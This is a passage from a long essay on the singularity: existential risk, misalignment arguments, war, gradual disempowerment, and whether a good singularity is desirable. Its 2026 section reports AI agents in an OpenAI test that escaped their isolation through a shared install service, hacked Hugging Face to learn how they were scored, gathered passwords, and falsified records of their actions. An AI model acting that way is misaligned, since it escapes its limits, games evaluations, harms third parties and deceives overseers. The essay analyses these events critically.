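Civilisation could also collapse repeatedly. If each industrial civilisation has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a singularity before it collapses, and each collapse has a 90 per cent chance of ending in recovery, the chance of eventually reaching one is 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 94 per cent. If only half of collapses end in recovery, the chance is 75 per cent. Even frequent collapses therefore don't make a singularity unlikely in the long run unless recovery is also unlikely or becomes harder each time.

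Haydn Belfield, who also wrote a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, though he doesn't rule them out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate afterwards. This is a serious worry for anyone hoping for a good singularity, because a civilisation that rebuilt its technology under a brutal regime might reach a singularity that few people today would want.

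### Faster growth as a way through danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology down to make the world safer is often a mistake. In their basic model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology, so a society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level. Suppose that humanity has to pass through a stage that carries a risk of 1 per cent a year. Its chance of surviving is 61 per cent if the stage lasts 50 years and 78 per cent if it lasts 25. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the risk would continue until it killed everyone. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

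Their argument depends on the risk eventually falling towards zero. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* describes what happens if it doesn't. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a century, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. But if it starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98 per cent, because the risks add up to only 2 per cent. According to the essay, no known force would push the risk down like this.

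Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that societies would spend more on safety as they grew richer. Richer people gain less from extra consumption, such as another holiday, and have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to pay more to reduce risk. Risk would then rise as dangerous technologies appeared and later fall as people spent more on controlling them, a pattern some economists think pollution follows. In their model, this secures a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer, and if safety spending can reduce risk faster than new technology raises it.

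The benefit of speed is small in their worked example. They assume that the risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and starts falling about 25 years from now, which gives humanity roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Another of their examples shows that faster progress can also do harm if safety doesn't keep up. In it, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)⁻², which shrinks over time regardless of how technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the risks over all future time add up to 2, and the chance of survival is exp(−2), or about 14 per cent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A singularity might resemble the second case, because laws and institutions change much more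 slowly than software.

Thorstad has also questioned whether the present is a brief dangerous period. A summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward* reports that he found three arguments for this view unconvincing, including one based on an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their new model survives his criticism, but it still assumes that governments respond sensibly to risk, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. A commenter in an online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, made the more practical objection that most people who worry about these risks are trying to increase the share of resources spent on safety, which could lower the peak risk without changing how fast the economy grows.

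In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks stopping growth is safe in a world that already has nuclear weapons. It is much less reassuring about technologies that are dangerous to develop, as superhuman AI might be. In the simplest model of that kind, each new technology carries a chance of catastrophe, and developing it sooner doesn't reduce that chance.

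## Catastrophes the transition itself could cause

Developing superhuman AI could itself cause an existential catastrophe, and getting through a dangerous period faster is little help if the danger comes from the technology at the end of it. People who worry about such a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Suppose a country can recover from any crisis that costs it less than 30 per cent of its income, and that fraud, cyberattacks and lost trust lower this limit by one percentage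 point a year. The country could recover from a 15 per cent loss today but not in 16 years, even if nothing dramatic happened in between.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch everyone. Society might manage any one of these problems, but they make one another worse. This is a thought experiment, and its weakest assumption is that the harms build up faster than people can repair them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain feedback that makes risks worse but none that limits them, so societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička is right that Kasirzadeh leaves out successful resistance. But in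 her example citizens do resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, which illustrates that resistance doesn't always help.

### Losing control of misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the starkest argument that this would be fatal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

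1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. Its goals differ from the intended ones, because training shapes what a machine does without letting engineers choose what it wants.
3. Almost any goals give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. It is capable enough to succeed.
5. So everyone dies, because people are in its way or need the resources it takes.

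Kasirzadeh describes two theses that support this kind of argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical theorem takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

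For the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. The philosopher William MacAskill replied in a review that developers have much more control than evolution did, since they can test a model in many situations and retrain it. He also thinks the book moves too quickly from imperfect goals to goals that would lead an AI to seize power. This seems to be the weakest step, because an AI that could get 95 per cent of what it wanted from a small, guaranteed share of the world's resources would prefer that to a takeover with less than a 95 per cent chance of success.

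Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer, which is that a superintelligence might be more than 95 per cent sure of winning. They also argue that tests on a machine too weak to take over reveal little about what it would do once it could, and that people could not recover from the first failure at that point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that people might get only one chance. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if people let such a process run at full speed.

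In a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a sudden leap in ability but do little to show that one will happen. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from many systems that are nearly as capable as the first dangerous one. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who expects an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't justify the certainty of the book's title. But the growing record of models that cheat on their tasks supports the argument's second premise.

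### Weapons and dangers nobody foresaw

AI that obeyed its users perfectly could still help one of them kill millions of people. For this to happen, AI would have to give would-be attackers abilities they now lack, at least one attacker would have to use those abilities, and both safeguards and defences would have to fail.

The first condition is the hardest to establish. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar group could do far worse with AI's help, and note that some AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on virology tests. But Aum fell far short of its ambitions even though it was well funded and had technically capable members. Its main difficulty may have been a lack of practical skill, which an AI that does well on tests doesn't necessarily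 provide.

The best reply is that AI could also coach people through practical problems, and that even a small improvement matters if many more people can try. Suppose ten groups could attempt a mass-casualty attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year would be about 0.1 per cent. If AI raised the number of groups to 1,000 without making any of them more competent, that chance would rise to about 9.5 per cent.

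Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) cites a team, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, that spent only a few hundred dollars making such a model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Defences are possible but slow. Nielsen points out that societies protect themselves from fire by changing buildings rather than matches, and that the United States spends more than $300 billion a year on this. Rodriguez's estimates suggest that even a successful attack would probably leave survivors.

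Nielsen is more worried about weapons that nobody has thought of yet. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. They expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought would stay inert took part in the reaction. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen argues that any understanding of nature deep enough to do great good also makes great harm possible. A superintelligence might uncover such dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while the defences would still depend on slow-moving institutions. Making the AI safe wouldn't solve this, because the danger lies in what it discovers. Nielsen therefore regards loss of control as one case of a wider problem.

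AI could also speed up some defences, such as designing vaccines. The weakest premise, though, is that nature contains what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple versions of the black balls in Bostrom's urn. He thinks a superintelligence would very likely find some, but he accepts that other people's intuitions differ and that a few examples rarely change them. Castle Bravo shows that excellent scientists can miss a danger in their own field. It is much weaker evidence that any undiscovered danger could end civilisation, since the mistake made one bomb two and a half times as powerful as planned. Physicists had also asked in 1946 whether such a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it wouldn't.

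### Sabotage and war between rivals

Fear of a rival's AI could start a war before anyone builds a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's project whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might give the rival weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing where submarines are hiding. The threatened state could respond by secretly disrupting the rival's training runs, by openly attacking its computers or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres.

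Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They present it as a way to keep the peace, since no state would bid for dominance if it expected its rivals to wreck the project. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

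Deterrence can fail, however. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage invite military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff very unstable. AI also has no clear equivalent of a nuclear test to show that a rival has crossed the line, so a government might attack because of a false alarm.

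The weakest premise in the argument that the transition could lead to war is that leaders would attack a nuclear-armed country over a danger they can't measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are at least as good evidence of restraint as of danger. Leaders might be less restrained if they expected to lose all power to resist within months.

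An AI race is dangerous even without an attack because it makes governments accept risks they would otherwise reject. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to test the first atomic bomb only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI. If three countries each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27 per cent.

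### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose its influence without an attack, a war or an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without people. A government funded by taxes, for example, needs healthy, productive citizens whether or not it respects their rights.

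AI could weaken people's influence over both companies and governments. Companies that let AI do the work and make the decisions would outcompete those that didn't. Wages pay for much of what people buy, so as wages fell, companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion. Each loss of influence would make the other harder to reverse.

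Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people receive 95 per cent of all income and AI-run businesses spend the rest on their own expansion. If people's income grows by 2 per cent a year and the businesses' income by 20 per cent, after 30 years people have 81 per cent more income but only about 13 per cent of the total. If the supply of land is fixed, and people and businesses together still spend the same share of total income on it, its price rises nearly fourteenfold and people can afford only about 13 per cent as much land as they could at the start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people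 who can't afford to survive, and places most of the remedies late in the process, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs.

The weakest premise is that people would let this happen. Pensioners and landowners have kept political power without working, and in the example above a tax on the AI-run businesses could easily make everyone richer. Jedlička expects much more conflict than Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a social singularity, and thinks the expectation of superhuman AI might cause one before the technology arrives.

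Jedlička's criticism gives reason to doubt that people would lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Workers have often won concessions by striking, though a strike has little force once machines can do the work. Pensioners, too, live in countries whose governments still depend on workers and soldiers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see. If it failed, the loss of power would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, provided it was permanent and destroyed most of humanity's potential.

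### Accidents in complex systems

People could also lose control through an ordinary accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By complex, he meant that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack for stopping it. He called such accidents "normal" because they arise from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

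At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve that should have closed stayed open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Perrow warned that adding safety devices can make this problem worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

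Aviation is the obvious counterexample to Perrow's theory. Aircraft are complex and leave little time for correcting errors, yet Nielsen reports that deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. The theory is also hard to test, because after an accident it is easy to decide that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled. But airlines became safe by studying crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. This method works for small accidents with AI, but no one would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

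### What AI agents did in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fits Perrow's description. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's hacking tests were supposed to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and they discovered they could use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services.

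Nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Many agents soon had the answers they needed but believed that OpenAI would also check how they had got them, so they broke in largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

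The Hugging Face breach looks more like a preventable failure than a normal accident. The coupling was much looser than at Three Mile Island, because OpenAI had weeks to act. In late May, one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the security team rebuilt the shared service after an outage without realising what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and the agents had a new message board within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI also had software that searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running during these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

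The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that knowingly exceed their permissions. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, although others refused to take part. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Some also learned to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found such changes, all small, in about 7 per cent of the records they assessed. They had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, so they may have missed things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine such cases in more depth and to look at which training caused the behaviour.

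The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, they got in one another's way, and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. To cause extinction, agents would need a goal that outlasted the task, a way to survive being switched off, and enough physical power to defeat everyone who resisted. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is more alarmed. Platformer quotes her as saying the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting with a takeover of the AI company. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden, lasting presence inside the company. Her figure is an estimate of how far AI has come, not how likely a takeover is, and AI would still need to go from acting on computers to having physical power.

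OpenAI responded to this and other warnings by pausing some of its work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after failures that its tests had not caught. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman saw "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's unreleased models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic continued to develop AI, and Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

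These pauses show that a company can slow down at considerable cost when it has clear evidence of danger. They give less reason to expect a company to slow down when the evidence is ambiguous or a competitor is close behind, and most came after the damage was done.

### How likely a catastrophe is

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was about 16 because a minority gave very high figures. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from any cause,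 so these answers are rough estimates that are sensitive to the wording of the question.

Forecasters with strong records give much lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. These estimates are lower than the survey's partly because the tournament's question counted only extinction, and only by 2100.

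| Group | Outcome | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 5 |
| Other AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 |

The institute later brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20 per cent among the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the medians were 40 and 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous.

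Another approach is to estimate the probability of each step in the argument and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave 65 per cent to the technology being feasible by then, 80 per cent to strong incentives to build it, 40 per cent to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, 65 per cent to some systems seeking power in harmful ways, 40 per cent to those systems disempowering nearly everyone, and 95 per cent to that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplied together they give about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The result depends heavily on the individual estimates, since giving every step 90 per cent would produce a total of 53 per cent.

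All these figures predate the events of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome was. The likelihood depends on how capable future systems become, how they tend to behave and where people deploy them. Better testing could settle some of the disagreement, but the report found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

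## Whether a successful singularity would be desirable

Some critics wouldn't want superintelligence even if it did what its makers intended, killed nobody, made diseases curable and made energy and goods cheap. They think it would take away people's independence, sense of purpose or equality. It is fairer to compare this future with the likely alternative, a world that still has cancer, dementia and poverty, than with a perfect one.

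### Government by better judges

A gradual loss of influence could end in catastrophe, but some people object to the loss even if the machines would rule kindly. Their argument runs like this:

1. People have reason to value governing themselves, as well as being governed well.
2. If machines make much better decisions, people who want good results will leave more and more decisions to them.
3. After a while, people will no longer understand the decisions well enough to take them back.
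4. So even a kind superintelligence would cost people something important.

One reply is that people already hand over decisions without feeling ruled. Airline passengers choose where to go and leave the flying to the pilots. A city could likewise let AI run its buses while residents decide how much to spend on them. This division is hard to maintain if the AI also gives better advice about spending. If residents overrule it ten times and regret it nine times, most will probably stop overruling it, even though they still have the right to.

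A more ambitious reply uses Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would agree on if they knew more and thought faster. If people would still want to govern themselves, a machine with this goal would let them, and might step in only to prevent disasters. But they would govern themselves only because the machine allowed it. Some political philosophers think that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Permanently fixing the machine's goal would remove that worry, but it would also prevent people from changing the goal.

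How much people would lose from a transfer of power depends on how much self-government they have now. One voter among 50 million almost never decides an election, and many people live under governments they can't vote out, so most individuals would lose little direct power. People would lose more collectively, because together they can still remove a government or ban a dangerous chemical. The argument is convincing against a transfer of power that people can't reverse, but much less so against one they can end at any time.

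### A life in which nobody needs to try

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that needs doing. The worry is that a good life requires purpose, and purpose requires goals that a person's own effort helps to achieve. If machines could achieve every goal better and more cheaply, human effort would be pointless.

Losing paid work is the milder form of this problem. Many retired people live happily by gardening, travelling and looking after grandchildren. Bostrom is more concerned with what he calls deep redundancy, in which activities like these lose their point too. A pill could replace exercise, a change to the brain could teach someone French overnight, and a robot might comfort a crying child better than a tired parent.

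Bostrom offers several answers. People in a solved world could feel great pleasure, and technology could remove boredom. Anyone who thinks pleasure is not enough could add experiences of beauty and understanding, and activities worth doing for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, where the rules forbid the easy way of winning. Finally, some goals depend on who achieves them. For example, a grandmother who wants her grandson to write to her won't be satisfied with a better letter from a machine.

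Chess supports Bostrom's point about games. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, yet people still devote their lives to the game. But chess players compete mainly with one another, so they lose little when a machine plays better. An engineer or a nurse whose satisfaction comes from being needed would lose more. A medical researcher could lose her life's purpose when a machine cured the disease she was studying. Her loss would be real, but it would be perverse to keep the disease so she could keep fighting it. Loss of purpose is therefore a drawback of a successful singularity, and probably a serious one for some people, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh the end of most illness. Many people today also do work that gives them little purpose and ruins their health.

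### Who gets the gains, and what the Earth can bear

All of this assumes that people share in the abundance. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubts that they would. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved the problem of making AI do what firms want, and governments leave markets alone. A firm can then invest whatever it has left after its payments:

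retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Firms that reinvest more of their earnings can grow faster, so competition favours firms that cut all other spending. Wages fall to the minimum that workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Owners lose out as well. If two firms of equal size each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, and one pays half of that to its owners while the other reinvests it all, the second will be about ten times as large as the first after 50 years. Eventually firms grow by selling to other firms, and nobody benefits from the growth.

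Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that such a share would buy little if food and land stayed scarce and firms drove up their prices, as AI-run businesses drive up land prices in the example of gradual disempowerment.

His ecological argument is that very efficient machines wouldn't necessarily use fewer resources. If a process needs half as much energy and firms then run it four times as often, total energy use doubles. Economists call this a rebound effect. Clean energy has limits too, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat now warms the planet far less than greenhouse gases do. But if the world relied on nuclear fusion, or on sunlight beamed from space, and its energy use grew by 20 per cent a year, waste heat would match the present effect of greenhouse gases in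 about 25 years. At 2 per cent a year it would take more than two centuries.

Machines could avoid the heat limit by doing the work that uses the most energy in space. The social argument is harder to answer, but it relies on governments doing almost nothing. A tax on firms' earnings, shared equally among citizens, would prevent competition from leading to poverty. Pueyo expects such reforms to fail because governments have already lost much of their power to global markets, nobody knows how to write rules for every kind of software, and people who lived off the firms would resemble parasites, which in nature usually survive only by breeding quickly. The comparison with parasites is weak, since pensioners and shareholders keep their incomes through legal protection. The other two obstacles are real, but neither makes a tax impossible.

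Pueyo prefers degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy based on sharing, cooperation and having enough. Auditors would rate firms on what they do for society and the environment, so that customers and governments could favour the better ones. He thinks this would also reduce the pressure to develop AI quickly. It might, but a country that adopted degrowth alone would fall behind its rivals, and people waiting for a cure would wait longer. He hopes that the rich will support the change once they realise that machines could replace them too. His argument gives good reasons to settle who owns and taxes AI before it becomes powerful, but much weaker reasons to reject a singularity whose gains people shared.

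### Good futures and the best ones

A future in which everyone is rich and healthy could still be a great disappointment. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates the chance of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, S, from the value of the future if that happens, F. He measures F as a fraction of the best feasible future, which he defines as one that would come about if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the possibilities. The expected value of the future is then

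S × F

He illustrates this with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is then 8 per cent. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it by only 2 points, to 10 per cent, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72 points, to 80 per cent. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

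The result depends heavily on F. Perfecting the future would be worth only four times as much as securing it if F were 50 per cent, and less than half as much if F were 90 per cent. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse therefore need to explain why a future that looks wonderful might achieve so little of what was possible.

They explain this partly by suggesting that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose there are five factors, such as how happy people are, how free they are and how they treat animals and digital minds. If a future scores 60 per cent on each, the average is 60 per cent, but the product is only about 8 per cent. One serious moral mistake could then ruin a future that was excellent in every other way, and people often fail to notice such mistakes, as when many educated people saw nothing wrong with slavery.

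Suffering could also cancel out much of the good. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. Suppose 90 of every 100 lives were happy and the other 10 were as unhappy as the others were happy. Counting unhappiness four times would leave a value of 90 − 40 = 50. Counting it ten times would give 90 − 100 = −10, so the future as a whole would be worse than nothing.

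Many people will think, for respectable reasons, that a merely good future is enough. Value might level off, so that a thousand flourishing planets are hardly better than one, in which case F would be high for any decent civilisation. Even if value doesn't level off, a person saved from drowning has no reason to regret the rescue just because it didn't also make them rich. Whether to hope for a singularity depends on whether it would be better than what would otherwise happen, and a future worth 10 per cent of the best could be far better than the present.

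MacAskill accepts that such a future could be wonderful by today's standards. His argument is about what altruists should work on, and he is not confident even about that, mostly because nobody knows how easy it is to improve the distant future. He also thinks people have almost no idea what the best future would be like, so he would aim for "viatopia", a state in which society faces little existential risk, keeps many options open and makes important decisions thoughtfully. Falling short of the best future is therefore a reason to avoid a singularity only if the singularity removes the chance to do better later.

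### Choices that nobody can undo

A singularity might cause lock-in, in which a society's early choices become permanent. Bad institutions have usually ended because rulers died, rivals grew stronger or conditions changed. Advanced AI could weaken all three causes. Rulers might live indefinitely or hand power to machines with exactly the same values. AI police could detect every plot, and a country far ahead in technology might have no serious rivals. Once researchers had made most possible discoveries, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order.

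A small change in how often institutions fail makes a large difference over time. A bad institution with a 10 per cent chance of ending in any decade has about a 1 in 200 chance of lasting 500 years. If AI cuts its chance of ending to 0.1 per cent a decade, its chance of lasting 500 years rises to 95 per cent.

Lock-in could also protect good institutions, such as a ban on slavery. But people would have to be sure they had chosen well, and past generations were often sure but wrong. MacAskill suggests slowing the intelligence explosion and making early agreements explicitly temporary, so that people have to reconsider them. The risk of locking in a mistake seems the most persuasive objection to a fast singularity that goes well at first, because it requires only that people might be wrong about what is good. It is a reason to develop superintelligence more slowly, not to reject it, and by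 Bostrom's arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, a delay of a few decades would lose almost nothing compared with a permanent mistake.

### Whether limits are good in themselves

Slack and variety can help a system survive, but some people value imperfection because they think limits, effort and death are part of what makes a life good, even where removing them would be perfectly safe. They argue that some goods consist in facing limits. Courage requires danger, achievement requires difficulty, and choosing one career or partner means something because nobody has time for them all. On this view, a singularity that removed the limits would also remove these goods.

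The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case against endless life in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years, and she has become bored and cold. Williams thought that an immortal person whose character stays the same will eventually have done everything that could interest someone like her. But if her character keeps changing, the person who lives on may hardly be her, a worry close to Vinge's doubt about minds that grow forever.

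Williams may have underestimated how well pleasures such as friendship, music and meals survive repetition. Even if he was right about endless life, he gave no reason to think that 80 years is long enough. People who could live for a thousand years could also choose to die when they had had enough, though having to make that choice might be a new burden.

Effort is easier to preserve than mortality because people can choose it, as marathon runners do when they could drive the same distance. But a limit people can drop at any moment isn't quite the same as one they can't escape, and climbing a mountain feels different when a robot will catch anyone who falls. Courage is also difficult to preserve. Rescuing a child from a fire is admirable only because the child is in danger, and nobody would create that danger to give people a chance to be brave.

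Another reply is that people adapt their values to what they can't change. Jon Elster examined this habit in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. When a large share of children died before growing up, many people found meaning in the loss, but hardly anyone would now bring those deaths back to regain that meaning. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on this kind of thinking called the reversal test. Someone who thinks it would be bad to live to 160 instead of 80 should say whether living to 40 would be better. If both changes seem bad, they need to explain why the present length is about right.

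The reversal test exposes a weakness in the defence of mortality, but it can be answered well. For example, a life might need room for childhood, work and old age without needing to be twice as long. The point about adaptation also counts against the singularity's supporters, because if people learn to value whatever they have, those who live after a singularity will probably approve of it whether or not it was a good idea. Their contentment would therefore be weak evidence that it was. Limits seem to have real value, but less than their defenders believe. That value is a better reason for people to keep some difficulties in their own lives than to impose illness and death on everyone else.

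### Whether the hope is a religion

Several critics suspect that people long for the singularity for the same reasons that others long for heaven. Big Think's *The Singularity and Its Discontents* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who calls it an "ultramodern religion" in which people must "wait politely as their very souls are made obsolete". Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, made the most detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in authors such as Kurzweil. Believers feel alienated from the present world, expect a new one soon, and hope to enter it in purified bodies or, for singularity believers, as software. In Science 2.0's *Singularity*, Vongehr attributes transhumanist dreams to a leftover religious hope of salvation, which he expects advanced minds to outgrow. Vox's *AI that's smarter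 than humans?* traces the link between technology and salvation to religious thinkers in the Middle Ages.

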